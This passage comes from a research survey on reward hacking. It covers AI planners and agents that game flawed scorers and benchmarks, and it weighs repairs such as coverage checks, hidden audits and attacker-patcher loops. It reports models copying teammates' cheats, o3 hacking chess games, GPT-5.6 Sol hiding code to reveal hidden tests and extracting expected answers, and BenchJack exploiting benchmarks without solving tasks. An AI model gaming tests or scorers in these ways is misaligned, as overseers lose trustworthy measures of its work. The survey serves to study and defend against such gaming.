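The 33% and 94% figures seem to come from different experiments, so the rise between them doesn't measure how much seeing an example of cheating influences agents. Two other results come from comparable groups. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

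Cheating counts as unprompted only when the agent has seen no example of it. A teammate's cheat shows an agent that a loophole exists and how to use it, so an agent that copies the cheat hasn't found the loophole itself. The example may also act as an informal instruction about what is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed only its label. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and most copied it when it was labelled as rejected. In a test where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated afterwards.

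Approval therefore makes a difference, but knowing the trick is often enough for a model to use it, even after seeing it rejected. This counts against the view that models only follow instructions, since a rejection is a fairly clear signal that the behaviour is unwelcome. It also counts against treating a model's gaming rate as a fixed trait, since the same model can cheat rarely or nearly always depending on its context.

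A planner that revises a plan over several rounds may also imitate its own earlier versions. If its second version leaves out a necessary step and gets a high score, that version stays in the conversation as an example of what works. Later omissions would then be partly imitation, so five gamed versions of one plan would be weaker evidence of a general tendency than five different gamed plans. Manchuliantsau's results don't show whether this happened, because the planner usually found its gamed version in the first or second round.

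### What each explanation predicts for a plan scorer

Most of this evidence comes from code, games and cybersecurity. The explanations lead to different predictions for a planner that revises business plans scored by a flawed formula, and researchers have only partly tested those predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Closest evidence from plans |
|---|---|---|
| The planner follows its instructions | Asking for a better plan, and forbidding it to drop necessary work, removes most of the gaming | Manchuliantsau asked for a higher score and did not compare this with other wordings |
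| Training makes the planner seek the grade | Models with more reinforcement learning game more, even when told not to | Training raised the share of historical loopholes found by 7.5 points in the rule-system experiment, but lowered it in the invented worlds |
| Any search finds the loophole | Random edits produce as many gamed plans, and more versions produce more of them | One random deletion left 21 of 26 plans scoring at least as high, but nobody compared equal numbers of edits |

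For this formula, the search explanation looks strongest, because five random deletions could plausibly have matched the planner. Selection would keep the shortened plans even if the planner didn't seek a high grade or understand that the score was flawed.

The instructions still matter, because a planner, unlike a random editor, can follow rules. If the prompt required every version to keep the work needed to reach the goal, a planner that obeyed would produce fewer gamed plans for the formula to choose from. The chess results suggest that this would reduce the problem but not remove it. When asked not to cheat, o3 hacked in only 12% of runs, but at that rate 20 attempts would include at least one hack 92% of the time. Since o3 never won fairly in Palisade's test, the best of 20 such games would nearly always be a hacked one.

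The effect of training would be much harder to see with this formula. If random edits find the loophole in most plans, a model that tries to raise its score has little room to do better, so similar results from two models would not show that their training was irrelevant. A fairer test would use a loophole that random edits rarely find, such as one that raises the score only if the planner removes two particular steps and rewords a third. Researchers could then give the same prompt to versions of one model from different stages of its training and see whether the later versions found the loophole more often.

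## How far can a score stand in for the real outcome of a plan?

A planner that never exploited a loophole could still produce bad plans, because the scorer might give high scores to plans that don't work. Someone can run hidden tests on software the same afternoon, but the medical-device company won't have a regulator's decision or its first sales for years. If the company stays private, outsiders may never learn whether it made money. The result also depends on the founders, who may carry out a good plan badly, or drop it and succeed with something else. In the second case, we would learn little about the plan from their success.

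A plan's score is a forecast, because the scorer has to produce it before the plan has an outcome. A test suite, by contrast, compares a program's output with answers that someone already has. Manchuliantsau draws this distinction in *From Checker to Forecaster*, which describes the venture-plan scorer and compares its scores with what later happened to real companies.

### Ranking, calibration and usefulness

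A scorer ranks well if plans that later succeed tend to score higher than plans that later fail. Only the order matters, so doubling every score would make no difference.

A scorer is well calibrated if about 40% of the steps it gives a 40% chance of success do succeed, and likewise for other probabilities. The staged formula is sensitive to calibration errors because it multiplies the probabilities. The medical-device plan had success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 and was worth $1.4 million. If each probability is really 0.1 lower, then in millions of dollars the launch stage is worth −3 + 0.4 × 40 = 13, the plan from approval onwards −2 + 0.3 × 13 = 1.9, and the whole plan −1 + 0.4 × 1.9 = −0.24. Overestimating each step's chance of success by 0.1 therefore makes a losing plan look worth funding.

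Checking calibration takes many completed steps. With 20 steps rated at 40%, the share that succeeds typically differs from 40% by about 11 percentage points by chance alone. Steps in the same plan also tend to succeed or fail together, so Manchuliantsau recommends treating each plan, rather than each step, as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

A score is useful if people get better results by acting on it. A scorer can rank plans well and still be useless to an investor who would have picked the same plans anyway. Usefulness is the hardest property to measure because nobody sees how a rejected plan would have done. The score can also influence the outcome, since plans that investors fund for their high scores may succeed partly because of the money.

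### Where the venture scorer's numbers come from

Each step's probability starts from a table of reference classes, which are groups of similar steps. The program then multiplies this starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence for and against the step. Each further piece of evidence counts for half as much as the one before it, relative to its weight, and the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A step that starts at 0.4 therefore ends up between 0.2 and 0.6, however much evidence there is. Manchuliantsau didn't test whether this adjustment improves the forecasts.

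The program calculates the cost of a step by multiplying the quantity of each resource by its unit price and adding up the results. If the total is below a minimum for that type of step, the program uses the minimum.

The value of reaching the goal is the size of the market, multiplied by the share the company could capture and by a factor for how well it could hold off competitors. In the medical-device example, a $1 billion market, a 5% share and a factor of 0.8 give $40 million. Raising the assumed share to 10% would raise the plan's score from 1.4 to 5.4, even though the plan itself would be the same. Manchuliantsau calls the final value a stand-in for ranking and doesn't present it as a realistic company valuation.

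A fixed program does all this arithmetic, and a language model's prose can't overwrite the result. But language models help classify the steps and extract the facts used in the calculation. If a model puts a step in too favourable a class, the step's probability rises even though the formula hasn't changed. The fixed program makes the score repeatable and auditable, but it doesn't ensure that the inputs are correct.

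### The test on 21 companies

Manchuliantsau used the same 26 Y Combinator companies as in the five-round experiment and reconstructed what an observer could have known about them at the time. Five had mixed outcomes, which left six successes and 15 failures. The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

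Six successes and 15 failures make 90 success-failure pairs, and each AUC is the share of those pairs ranked in the right order, with ties counting as half.

| Scorer | AUC | Pairs in the right order | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, company named | 0.761 | 68.5 of 90 | 0.515 to 0.944 |
| Score for the whole description | 0.756 | 68 of 90 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| Simple fixed rule | 0.700 | 63 of 90 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
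| Language-model judge, company hidden | 0.678 | 61 of 90 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
| Staged expected value | about 0.61 | 55 of 90 | not reported |
| Product of the step probabilities | 0.333 | 30 of 90 | 0.092 to 0.606 |

The interval around the AUC of 0.756 includes 0.5, so the scorer may do no better than chance. Individual companies had a large effect on the AUC. The highest-scoring company was a failure, and one of the two strongest successes, a local delivery business, scored lower than 12 of the 15 failures. If the delivery business had scored highest instead, the AUC would have been 0.89.

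The AUC of 0.756 also belongs to a score that the planner did not optimise, one that rates the company's description as a whole. The planner raised the staged expected value, which requires breaking the plan into steps. Manchuliantsau had registered a test of whether the steps would improve the ranking. The staged score's AUC was 0.144 lower than the whole-description score's (interval from 0.471 lower to 0.176 higher) and 0.089 lower than the simple rule's. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, so the steps may not have hurt, but there is no sign that they helped. If the staged score's true AUC is 0.61, putting the result two standard errors above chance would take roughly 55 successes and 55 failures.

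The result may be weak partly because a model built each chain of steps from a one-sentence description, not from the company's actual plan. In 58% of the chains, the model labelled the first step as already observed, which suggests that it often treated a description of a product as proof that people were using it.

The outcomes are uncertain too, because the labels reduce funding, revenue, survival and changes of direction to success or failure, and a company can raise a lot of money with a poor plan. Manchuliantsau also can't rule out having used some of these companies while developing the scorer, so the results may make it look better than it is.

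Using old companies avoids the wait for outcomes, but a language model's training data may already include those outcomes. The judge's AUC was 0.678 without the companies' names and 0.761 with them. The difference is small enough to be chance, but memorised outcomes could also explain it. Hiding the names doesn't fully solve the problem, because Manchuliantsau's case list marks four of the six successes as recognisable, compared with two of the 15 failures.

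Manchuliantsau therefore proposes registering new plans in advance, freezing the scorer and checking agreed milestones after 30, 90 or 180 days. This would test the step probabilities much faster, but it would not test the final value, which depends on the company's eventual market share. Most of the staged score's ability to separate successes from failures came from that value, in particular from the size of the market.

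### What "honest" means without outcomes

No company carried out the revised plans from the five-round experiment, so nobody could check whether the target had risen. Manchuliantsau counts a plan as honestly improved if its score rose and it passed the listed checks. That doesn't show that a company following the revised plan would do better.

The companies' results give a more specific reason for doubt, which is that the planner was optimising the part of the formula with the least evidence behind it. The planner had to keep the plan's goal, so it could raise the score only by changing the steps, with their costs and probabilities. The goal's value, which was supposed to stay the same, accounted for most of the score's ability to separate successes from failures. Ranking the companies by the product of their step probabilities put most pairs in the wrong order, partly because ambitious plans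 tend to have more steps.

This evidence compares different companies, though, and the steps might matter more when comparing two versions of one plan. Some improvements also don't need a record of past outcomes to justify them. If the medical-device company really can develop the same device for $0.8 million instead of $1 million, the plan is better. The doubt applies to gains that depend on the scorer's estimates, such as replacing one sales strategy with another from a more favourable reference class. Asking a language-model judge wouldn't resolve that doubt, since Manchuliantsau's judge preferred the shortened plan in every pair.

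### Research ideas before and after execution

Research ideas are one of the few kinds of plan that people have scored, carried out and scored again in more than a handful of cases. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. All 43 ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the central method, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

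An earlier group of experts had already rated the same ideas on paper. The table gives the average ratings out of 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

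Before execution, the AI ideas scored clearly higher on every criterion. Afterwards they scored lower on every criterion, although with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' ratings fell by more, and this difference was statistically significant on all four criteria.

The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers saw that some methods barely beat a basic prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had mentioned before.

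Changes during execution explain only a little of it. Six AI ideas had included studies with human raters, which made them more exciting as proposals, and the researchers replaced those studies with cheaper automatic ratings. Leaving out all six didn't change the conclusions.

Selection may be part of the explanation. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system produced 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. If the ranking favored ideas that sound impressive, and human reviewers do too, the surviving ideas would look better on paper than they were. Si and colleagues could have tested this by also carrying out some low-ranked AI ideas, but they didn't.

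An idea's expert ratings before execution correlated only weakly with its ratings afterward, and for the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. This may be more worrying than the averages for anyone hoping to use expert ratings to choose between individual plans. It also affects how much weight to put on the experts in Goel and colleagues' experiment. Their opinion, though independent of the scorer, was still a forecast that the trained model's research plans were more likely to lead to better outcomes.

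The language model in this study is now old, and newer models may write ideas that hold up better. The final ratings are also opinions, though about results rather than proposals. Repeating the study with a current model would be a lot of work, since the original took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time for 43 ideas.

### A score that cheating made unreadable

Fast, automatic checking doesn't guarantee a meaningful score either. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that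 contained the expected answer.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
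|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks legitimately, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved all of them. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

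Even the model's rank was unclear. At 11.3 hours, it would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not much more capable than its leading rivals.

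The same problem is worse for business plans. Manchuliantsau's detector flagged 53 of the 54 revisions that raised a score, so discarding the flagged ones would leave only one. METR could read what the model did and compare it with a definite right answer, which a business plan doesn't have.

People can still judge work that no program can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human judges are harder to satisfy with a coding trick, but they can also overrate a proposal that nobody has carried out, as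 experts did with the research ideas.

### When a rough ranking is good enough

Investors have to choose before enough outcomes are in to test a plan scorer properly, and the alternative to an imperfect score may be an even less reliable hunch. Of the five companies that Manchuliantsau's whole-description score ranked highest, three succeeded, compared with an average of 1.4 for five companies picked at random. This is weak evidence, but an investor with 200 applications and time to read 50 could reasonably use a score like this to decide which to read first. They should try the simplest scorer before a complicated one, since the simple rule also had three successes in its top five.

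A ranking can be reliable even when the numbers behind it aren't, as with METR's time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed them to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every model's result by the same factor changes neither the growth rate nor the ranking. The trend might still be biased if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

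A rough ranking is most trustworthy when the scorer makes similar errors on all the plans, or when the plans differ so much in quality that the errors rarely change their order. It also helps if the people or models who wrote the plans never saw the score. These conditions may hold reasonably well for an investor sorting applications from 200 unrelated companies.

Heavy optimisation undermines them, starting with the differences in quality. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The chance that the scorer puts two random plans in the right order is

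1/2 + arctan(σ_q / σ_e) / π.

If σ_q and σ_e are equal, the scorer is right 75% of the time. But later versions of one plan may differ much less in quality than plans from unrelated companies. If σ_q falls to a fifth of σ_e, the scorer is right only 56% of the time, even though its errors are no larger. The true figure could be higher because errors that all the versions share would cancel out, but this is less likely when a revision changes what the scorer misjudges, such as whether the plan mentions a necessary step.

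Optimisation also changes the kind of plan the scorer has to rate. The 21 companies' descriptions predate any attempt to raise their scores, so even a perfect AUC on them would be weak evidence of how well the scorer rates plans after 100 rounds of revision. For the same reason, the robot scorer ranked recorded clips well but did badly on the planner's own proposals.

Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past projects to predict which new ideas will work. They would use it to filter ideas, and possibly as the reward when training models to write them. The predictor could help with filtering if it ranks new ideas better than reviewers do. As a reward, it would become another fixed scorer, and models would learn to write ideas it overrates. Its accuracy on past projects wouldn't show whether this was happening, so someone would have to carry out a sample of the ideas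 it rates highest, at about 100 hours each, and test new samples as training changes the ideas.

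## Does repairing the scorer stop the gaming?

The shortened medical-device plan scores well because the formula can't tell that the approval step is missing. Someone who knows this could repair the scorer in four ways:

- Refuse to score a plan that claims sales without listing the work needed to sell legally.
- Score the plan, but charge it for the missing work.
- Measure more of what matters, for example by also testing whether the company could legally sell at each stage.
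- Write a rule against each loophole as it turns up.

The best repairs ensure that the highest-scoring plan available does not game the scorer, so even a perfect search will not end at a gamed plan. Other repairs leave a gamed plan with the highest score and only make it harder to find. Stopping the search early, as Bakshi and Bose's robot controller did, is one of these weaker repairs. A longer search or a better planner could still find the gamed plan.

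### Refusing to score incomplete plans

Manchuliantsau tested refusal with the typed-state check described earlier. If the check finds an uncovered change in a plan's record, the program withholds the score and lists the missing work. It withheld the score from all 26 shortened plans and from none of the 26 originals.

In a second run of the five-round experiment, the planner received the check's verdict and its list of missing work along with the score.

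| Result | Score only | Score and check |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for which the model found a higher-scoring version with an uncovered change | 21 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| Plans with an honest improvement by the strict test | 1 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| Revisions that deleted or merged steps | 74 of 130 | 57 of 130 |

After a refusal, the planner's next revision covered the missing work in 47 of 54 cases. The rise from 1 honest improvement to 13 is much too large to be chance.

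The fall from 21 to 17 could easily be chance, so the planner may have been about as likely as before to try a gamed version. But the program no longer released a score for the versions it caught, so a user who picked the highest-scoring plan wouldn't have chosen one of them. Refusing to score gamed versions therefore changes which plan scores highest, as long as the check's records are right.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the refusals. The planner also received a list of what to add, which might have helped even if the program had released every score. A third run with the list but no refusals would separate the two effects.

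The check also helped determine which improvements counted as honest, so it wasn't a held-out measure. Ten revised plans passed the check even though, according to the separate structural measure, they skipped part of the original chain. In those cases, the planner may simply have learned to satisfy the check.

### Charging for the missing work

Refusing to release a score leaves the user without one, so Manchuliantsau also tried releasing a score but removing the value of the final goal whenever the path to it contained an uncovered change. The registered prediction was that the shortened plans would lose their advantage, but they mostly kept it. Before the change, 21 of the 26 shortened plans scored at least as high as the originals, and afterwards 18 still did.

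The medical-device example shows how this can happen. Without the $40 million from a successful launch, the shortened plan scores −1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −2.5, well below the complete plan's 1.4. But if approval costs $12 million instead of $2 million, the complete plan scores −1 + 0.5 × (−12 + 0.4 × 17) = −3.6. The shortened plan still scores −2.5, so it wins by losing less money.

Manchuliantsau found that in the remaining wins, both versions of the plan scored below zero. An investor who funds only plans with non-negative scores would reject both, but a planner that has to raise the score would still gain from cutting the step.

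Adding back only the missing cost would do even less. In the original example, deleting approval raised the plan's score by 6.1 points, and only 1 of those points came from the saved cost. Adding approval's $2 million to the launch cost would remove only that 1 point. To cancel the whole gain, the scorer would have to add $12.2 million, about six times what approval costs. The same charge would also take 6.1 points off a plan that correctly leaves out approval because its product doesn't need it.

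### When the planner writes the records

The coverage check is only as reliable as the records it reads. In a further test on six plans, Manchuliantsau used a planner that knew how the check worked and could also write the records. The planner got a plan with missing work past the check in all six cases, each on its first revision. Requiring the records to cite the source material didn't prevent this.

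Minimum costs did better because they don't depend on how much work the plan describes. Manchuliantsau made the scorer's existing minimum for each type of step rise with the size of the change claimed for the step.

| Protection | Gamed plans that beat the honest version | Gamed plans that raised a negative score to zero or above |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage check alone | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| With source citations | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
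| With minimum costs | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| With both | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

With only six plans, a fall from six to three could be chance, but a fall from five to none is less likely to be. The minimum costs reduced how much a plan could gain by leaving out work, but nothing checked whether anyone would do that work, so some plans still scored higher by gaming.

A similar problem arises when models write their own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Atari video games, together with tests of those programs. On Pong, six of the seven models ended up with programs that lost every point, yet these programs scored between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on the models' own tests. This can happen without dishonesty, because a model that misunderstands the game can build the same mistake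 into both the program and its tests.

Guo and colleagues then added a hidden audit that the models could neither write nor read. It compared each new program with the previous one and reported only whether to keep the new one. On Breakout, another Atari game, all six models in this comparison did better with the audit. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 7.4 to 15.2. Each average comes from only three runs, though, and scores sometimes varied widely between runs. When the models could also see the audit's scores, five of the six did worse than with the hidden audit and one did equally well.

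Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any check that relies on evidence the planner can see. Let α be the chance that the check rejects an acceptable revision and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − D,

where D measures how different the two kinds of revision look to the check. (Precisely, D is the largest difference between the probabilities that acceptable and harmful revisions give to the same observation.) If D is 0.1, a check that rejects only 5% of acceptable revisions must let through at least 85% of harmful ones.

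Manchuliantsau's test with planner-written records fell at the extreme end of this trade-off. The check let through all six honest plans and all six gamed ones, as it would if D were zero. If honest and gamed records really look the same, reading them more cleverly can't help. The check would need evidence from someone other than the planner, such as an expert's list of the work the plan requires.

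### Asking the planner to check itself

Developers can also leave the scorer as it is and ask the planner to check its own work for gaming. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested this on the kernel and scheduling tasks described earlier. From time to time, the agent reviewed its past edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the scorer. Any warning went into its later prompts. The table shows the percentage of results that counted as reward hacking.

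| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviews reduced gaming on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in two of the four settings. Some of this may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps would help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't. Reviewing each visible improvement had the best result on KernelBench but the worst on ALE-Bench, where the study used only ten problems.

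A lower gaming rate also doesn't necessarily mean the agent made more real improvements, since a cautious agent might produce fewer gains of any kind. Because the scorer stayed the same, a gamed program could still have the highest score, and self-review can only steer the search away from it.

Liu and colleagues asked their trained planner to judge the loopholes it had found in the simulated rule systems, and it flagged 37% of them on average. It was reliable when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, but it often missed loopholes that came from unclear procedures or from interactions between several institutions' rules. A business plan that leaves out a step may be even harder for the model that wrote it to flag, because the omission leaves no suspicious wording.

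### Testing more of the target

Zhao and colleagues widened SpecBench's visible tests, which normally check one feature at a time. In one version, the agents also saw tests that combined features. In another, the combinations were about as hard as those in the hidden tests. The hidden tests stayed the same.

The results varied widely between tasks. On the SQL database, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 when the agents could see combination tests. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the database agents could already write the combined features but had lacked feedback on them. On the compiler, the extra tests imposed conflicting requirements on closely connected code.

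The database result is less precise than it looks, because 26 points is only about three of that task's 11 hidden tests. The gap can also shrink because an agent fails more of the visible tests, which had become harder. Only a rise in the hidden scores would show that wider tests produce better programs.

Wider tests change which program scores highest only if the gamed program does worse on them than an honest one. A database whose features fail when used together would lose points, but a lookup table like the one Codex submitted as a compiler would not, because the agent can add the new answers to the table. Tests that the agent never sees would catch the lookup table.

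For a business plan, the equivalent of a wider test might be asking whether the company may legally sell its product. That would catch a plan that omits approval, but not one that omits a factory. The planner could then gain by leaving out the factory instead.

### Patching loopholes one at a time

Patching works well when the loophole is simple and the patch removes it completely. Thaman added stricter checks on each step of the office and programming tasks described earlier, protected the grading files, and reduced the agent's access to files it didn't need. Across 13 models, the share of cases with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. o3 solved the log-search task honestly when the folder of the grader's data was no longer available.

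The study used fixed rules to detect exploits, so it could have missed new kinds that appeared after the hardening. Thaman also expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle loopholes.

Patching worked less well in Liu and colleagues' simulated rule systems, where the loopholes were in the rules themselves. In five of these systems, the researchers extended the training from 10 rounds to 100, adding rules against earlier exploits as it went on.

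| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |

The planner kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds, but in most of the environments its best score came early. Later plans often reused the same underlying trick, reworded to comply with the patches, but scored lower. The patches didn't stop the gaming, but they seem to have lowered the scores it earned.

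Many patches failed because they restricted how an exploit appeared in the score without fixing the mechanism behind it. Some automatic patches did fix the mechanism. In the drug-patent environment, the first patch closed a loophole that had let drug makers obtain several 30-month delays against a generic competitor. The US Congress closed the same loophole in 2003, and the model may have known about that law from its training data.

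In four of the five environments, no plan passed in the final round. The planner may have run out of loopholes, or the accumulated rules may have become so strict that ordinary plans broke them too. The pass rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it may be based on as few as six plans per environment.

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties by factors from 0 to 20 across all 32 historical environments. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the planner still found most of the known ones. We would expect this if the best loopholes avoid the outcomes that carry penalties.

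Changes to the training method also had little effect. On three high-stakes sets of rules, the planner normally found 70% of the known loopholes. The most effective change, which made its plans less varied, reduced this to 57%. Less varied plans would presumably also contain fewer legitimate improvements.

### Looking for loopholes before the planner does

Developers can also use AI agents to attack a scorer before anyone relies on it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, BenchJack, which reads a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and builds a working exploit. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

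A second agent then patched each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten patched benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of patching reduced the share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The four that improved started with better designs, including stronger separation between the agent and the scorer. In some of the others, the agent and the scorer ran in the same process, so the agent could get around each new patch. Wang and colleagues conclude that flaws like these are design choices that a patch can't undo. Moving the scorer out of the agent's reach means that tampering with it is no longer the best way to get a high score, even through exploits nobody has thought of yet.

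A zero from BenchJack means that BenchJack found no exploit, and a different attacker might still find one. In the method from *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one agent attacks the scorer, another patches it, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. Zhong, Segal and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to attack and patch, then tested the repairs against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, with or without hints about known exploits.

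| Scorer | Type of attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | No hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | No hints | 39% | 17% |

All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment shared one scorer, so a patch written for one task could protect the rest. Patching was much less effective on Terminal Bench, which has many different tasks and checks.

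In one variation on KernelBench, the attacker couldn't read the scoring code and the tasks didn't share patches. After two rounds the attacker found no more exploits, so the loop stopped and the scorer was classed as robust. But 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks with known exploits still worked. Failure to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe, unless the attacker is good at finding them.

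The attackers in both studies had instructions to cheat, so their success rates don't show how often a planner would game these scorers unprompted. Such attackers are still useful for repairing a scorer, because they may find in a few attempts flaws that an ordinary planner would find only in a long search.

### Honest work that a repair rejects

A scorer can prevent gaming by rejecting everything, including honest solutions. By the final round of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench repair, the scorer rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the original had accepted 98%. To save time, they had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, and one defence blocked a standard way of submitting custom code, which the reference solution did not use. Relaxing two defences brought acceptance back to 98% without letting any of the tested attacks through.

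On Terminal Bench, where a language model did act as solver, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. For example, a new test in a debugging task compared each program's calculations with those of a reference program. It caught programs that faked their results but also rejected programs that solved the problem slightly differently. A single solver can confirm that at least one honest solution still passes, but not that all do.

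Other repairs have much smaller downsides. In Thaman's experiment, the success rate was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% afterwards, a difference well within chance. Removing access to the answers doesn't affect an agent that never needed them. In SpecBench, the specification already required the combinations that the extra tests checked, so a correct program would pass them. The main drawback there is the work of writing the tests.

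Some scorers can't be repaired without rejecting honest work, because honest work and gaming look the same in the data the scorer uses. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, deleting the file without overwriting it leaves the same visible result. The business-plan formula also can't distinguish a necessary approval from a pointless certificate, so any repair that uses only the formula's numbers must either accept the deletion of a necessary approval or reject the deletion of a pointless certificate.

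Manchuliantsau's coverage check uses more than those numbers, but nobody has measured how often it rejects legitimately shortened plans. A founder could answer a mistaken rejection by explaining why the missing step wasn't needed. If the planner writes that explanation, someone else has to check it, because the planner could also write one after dropping a necessary step.
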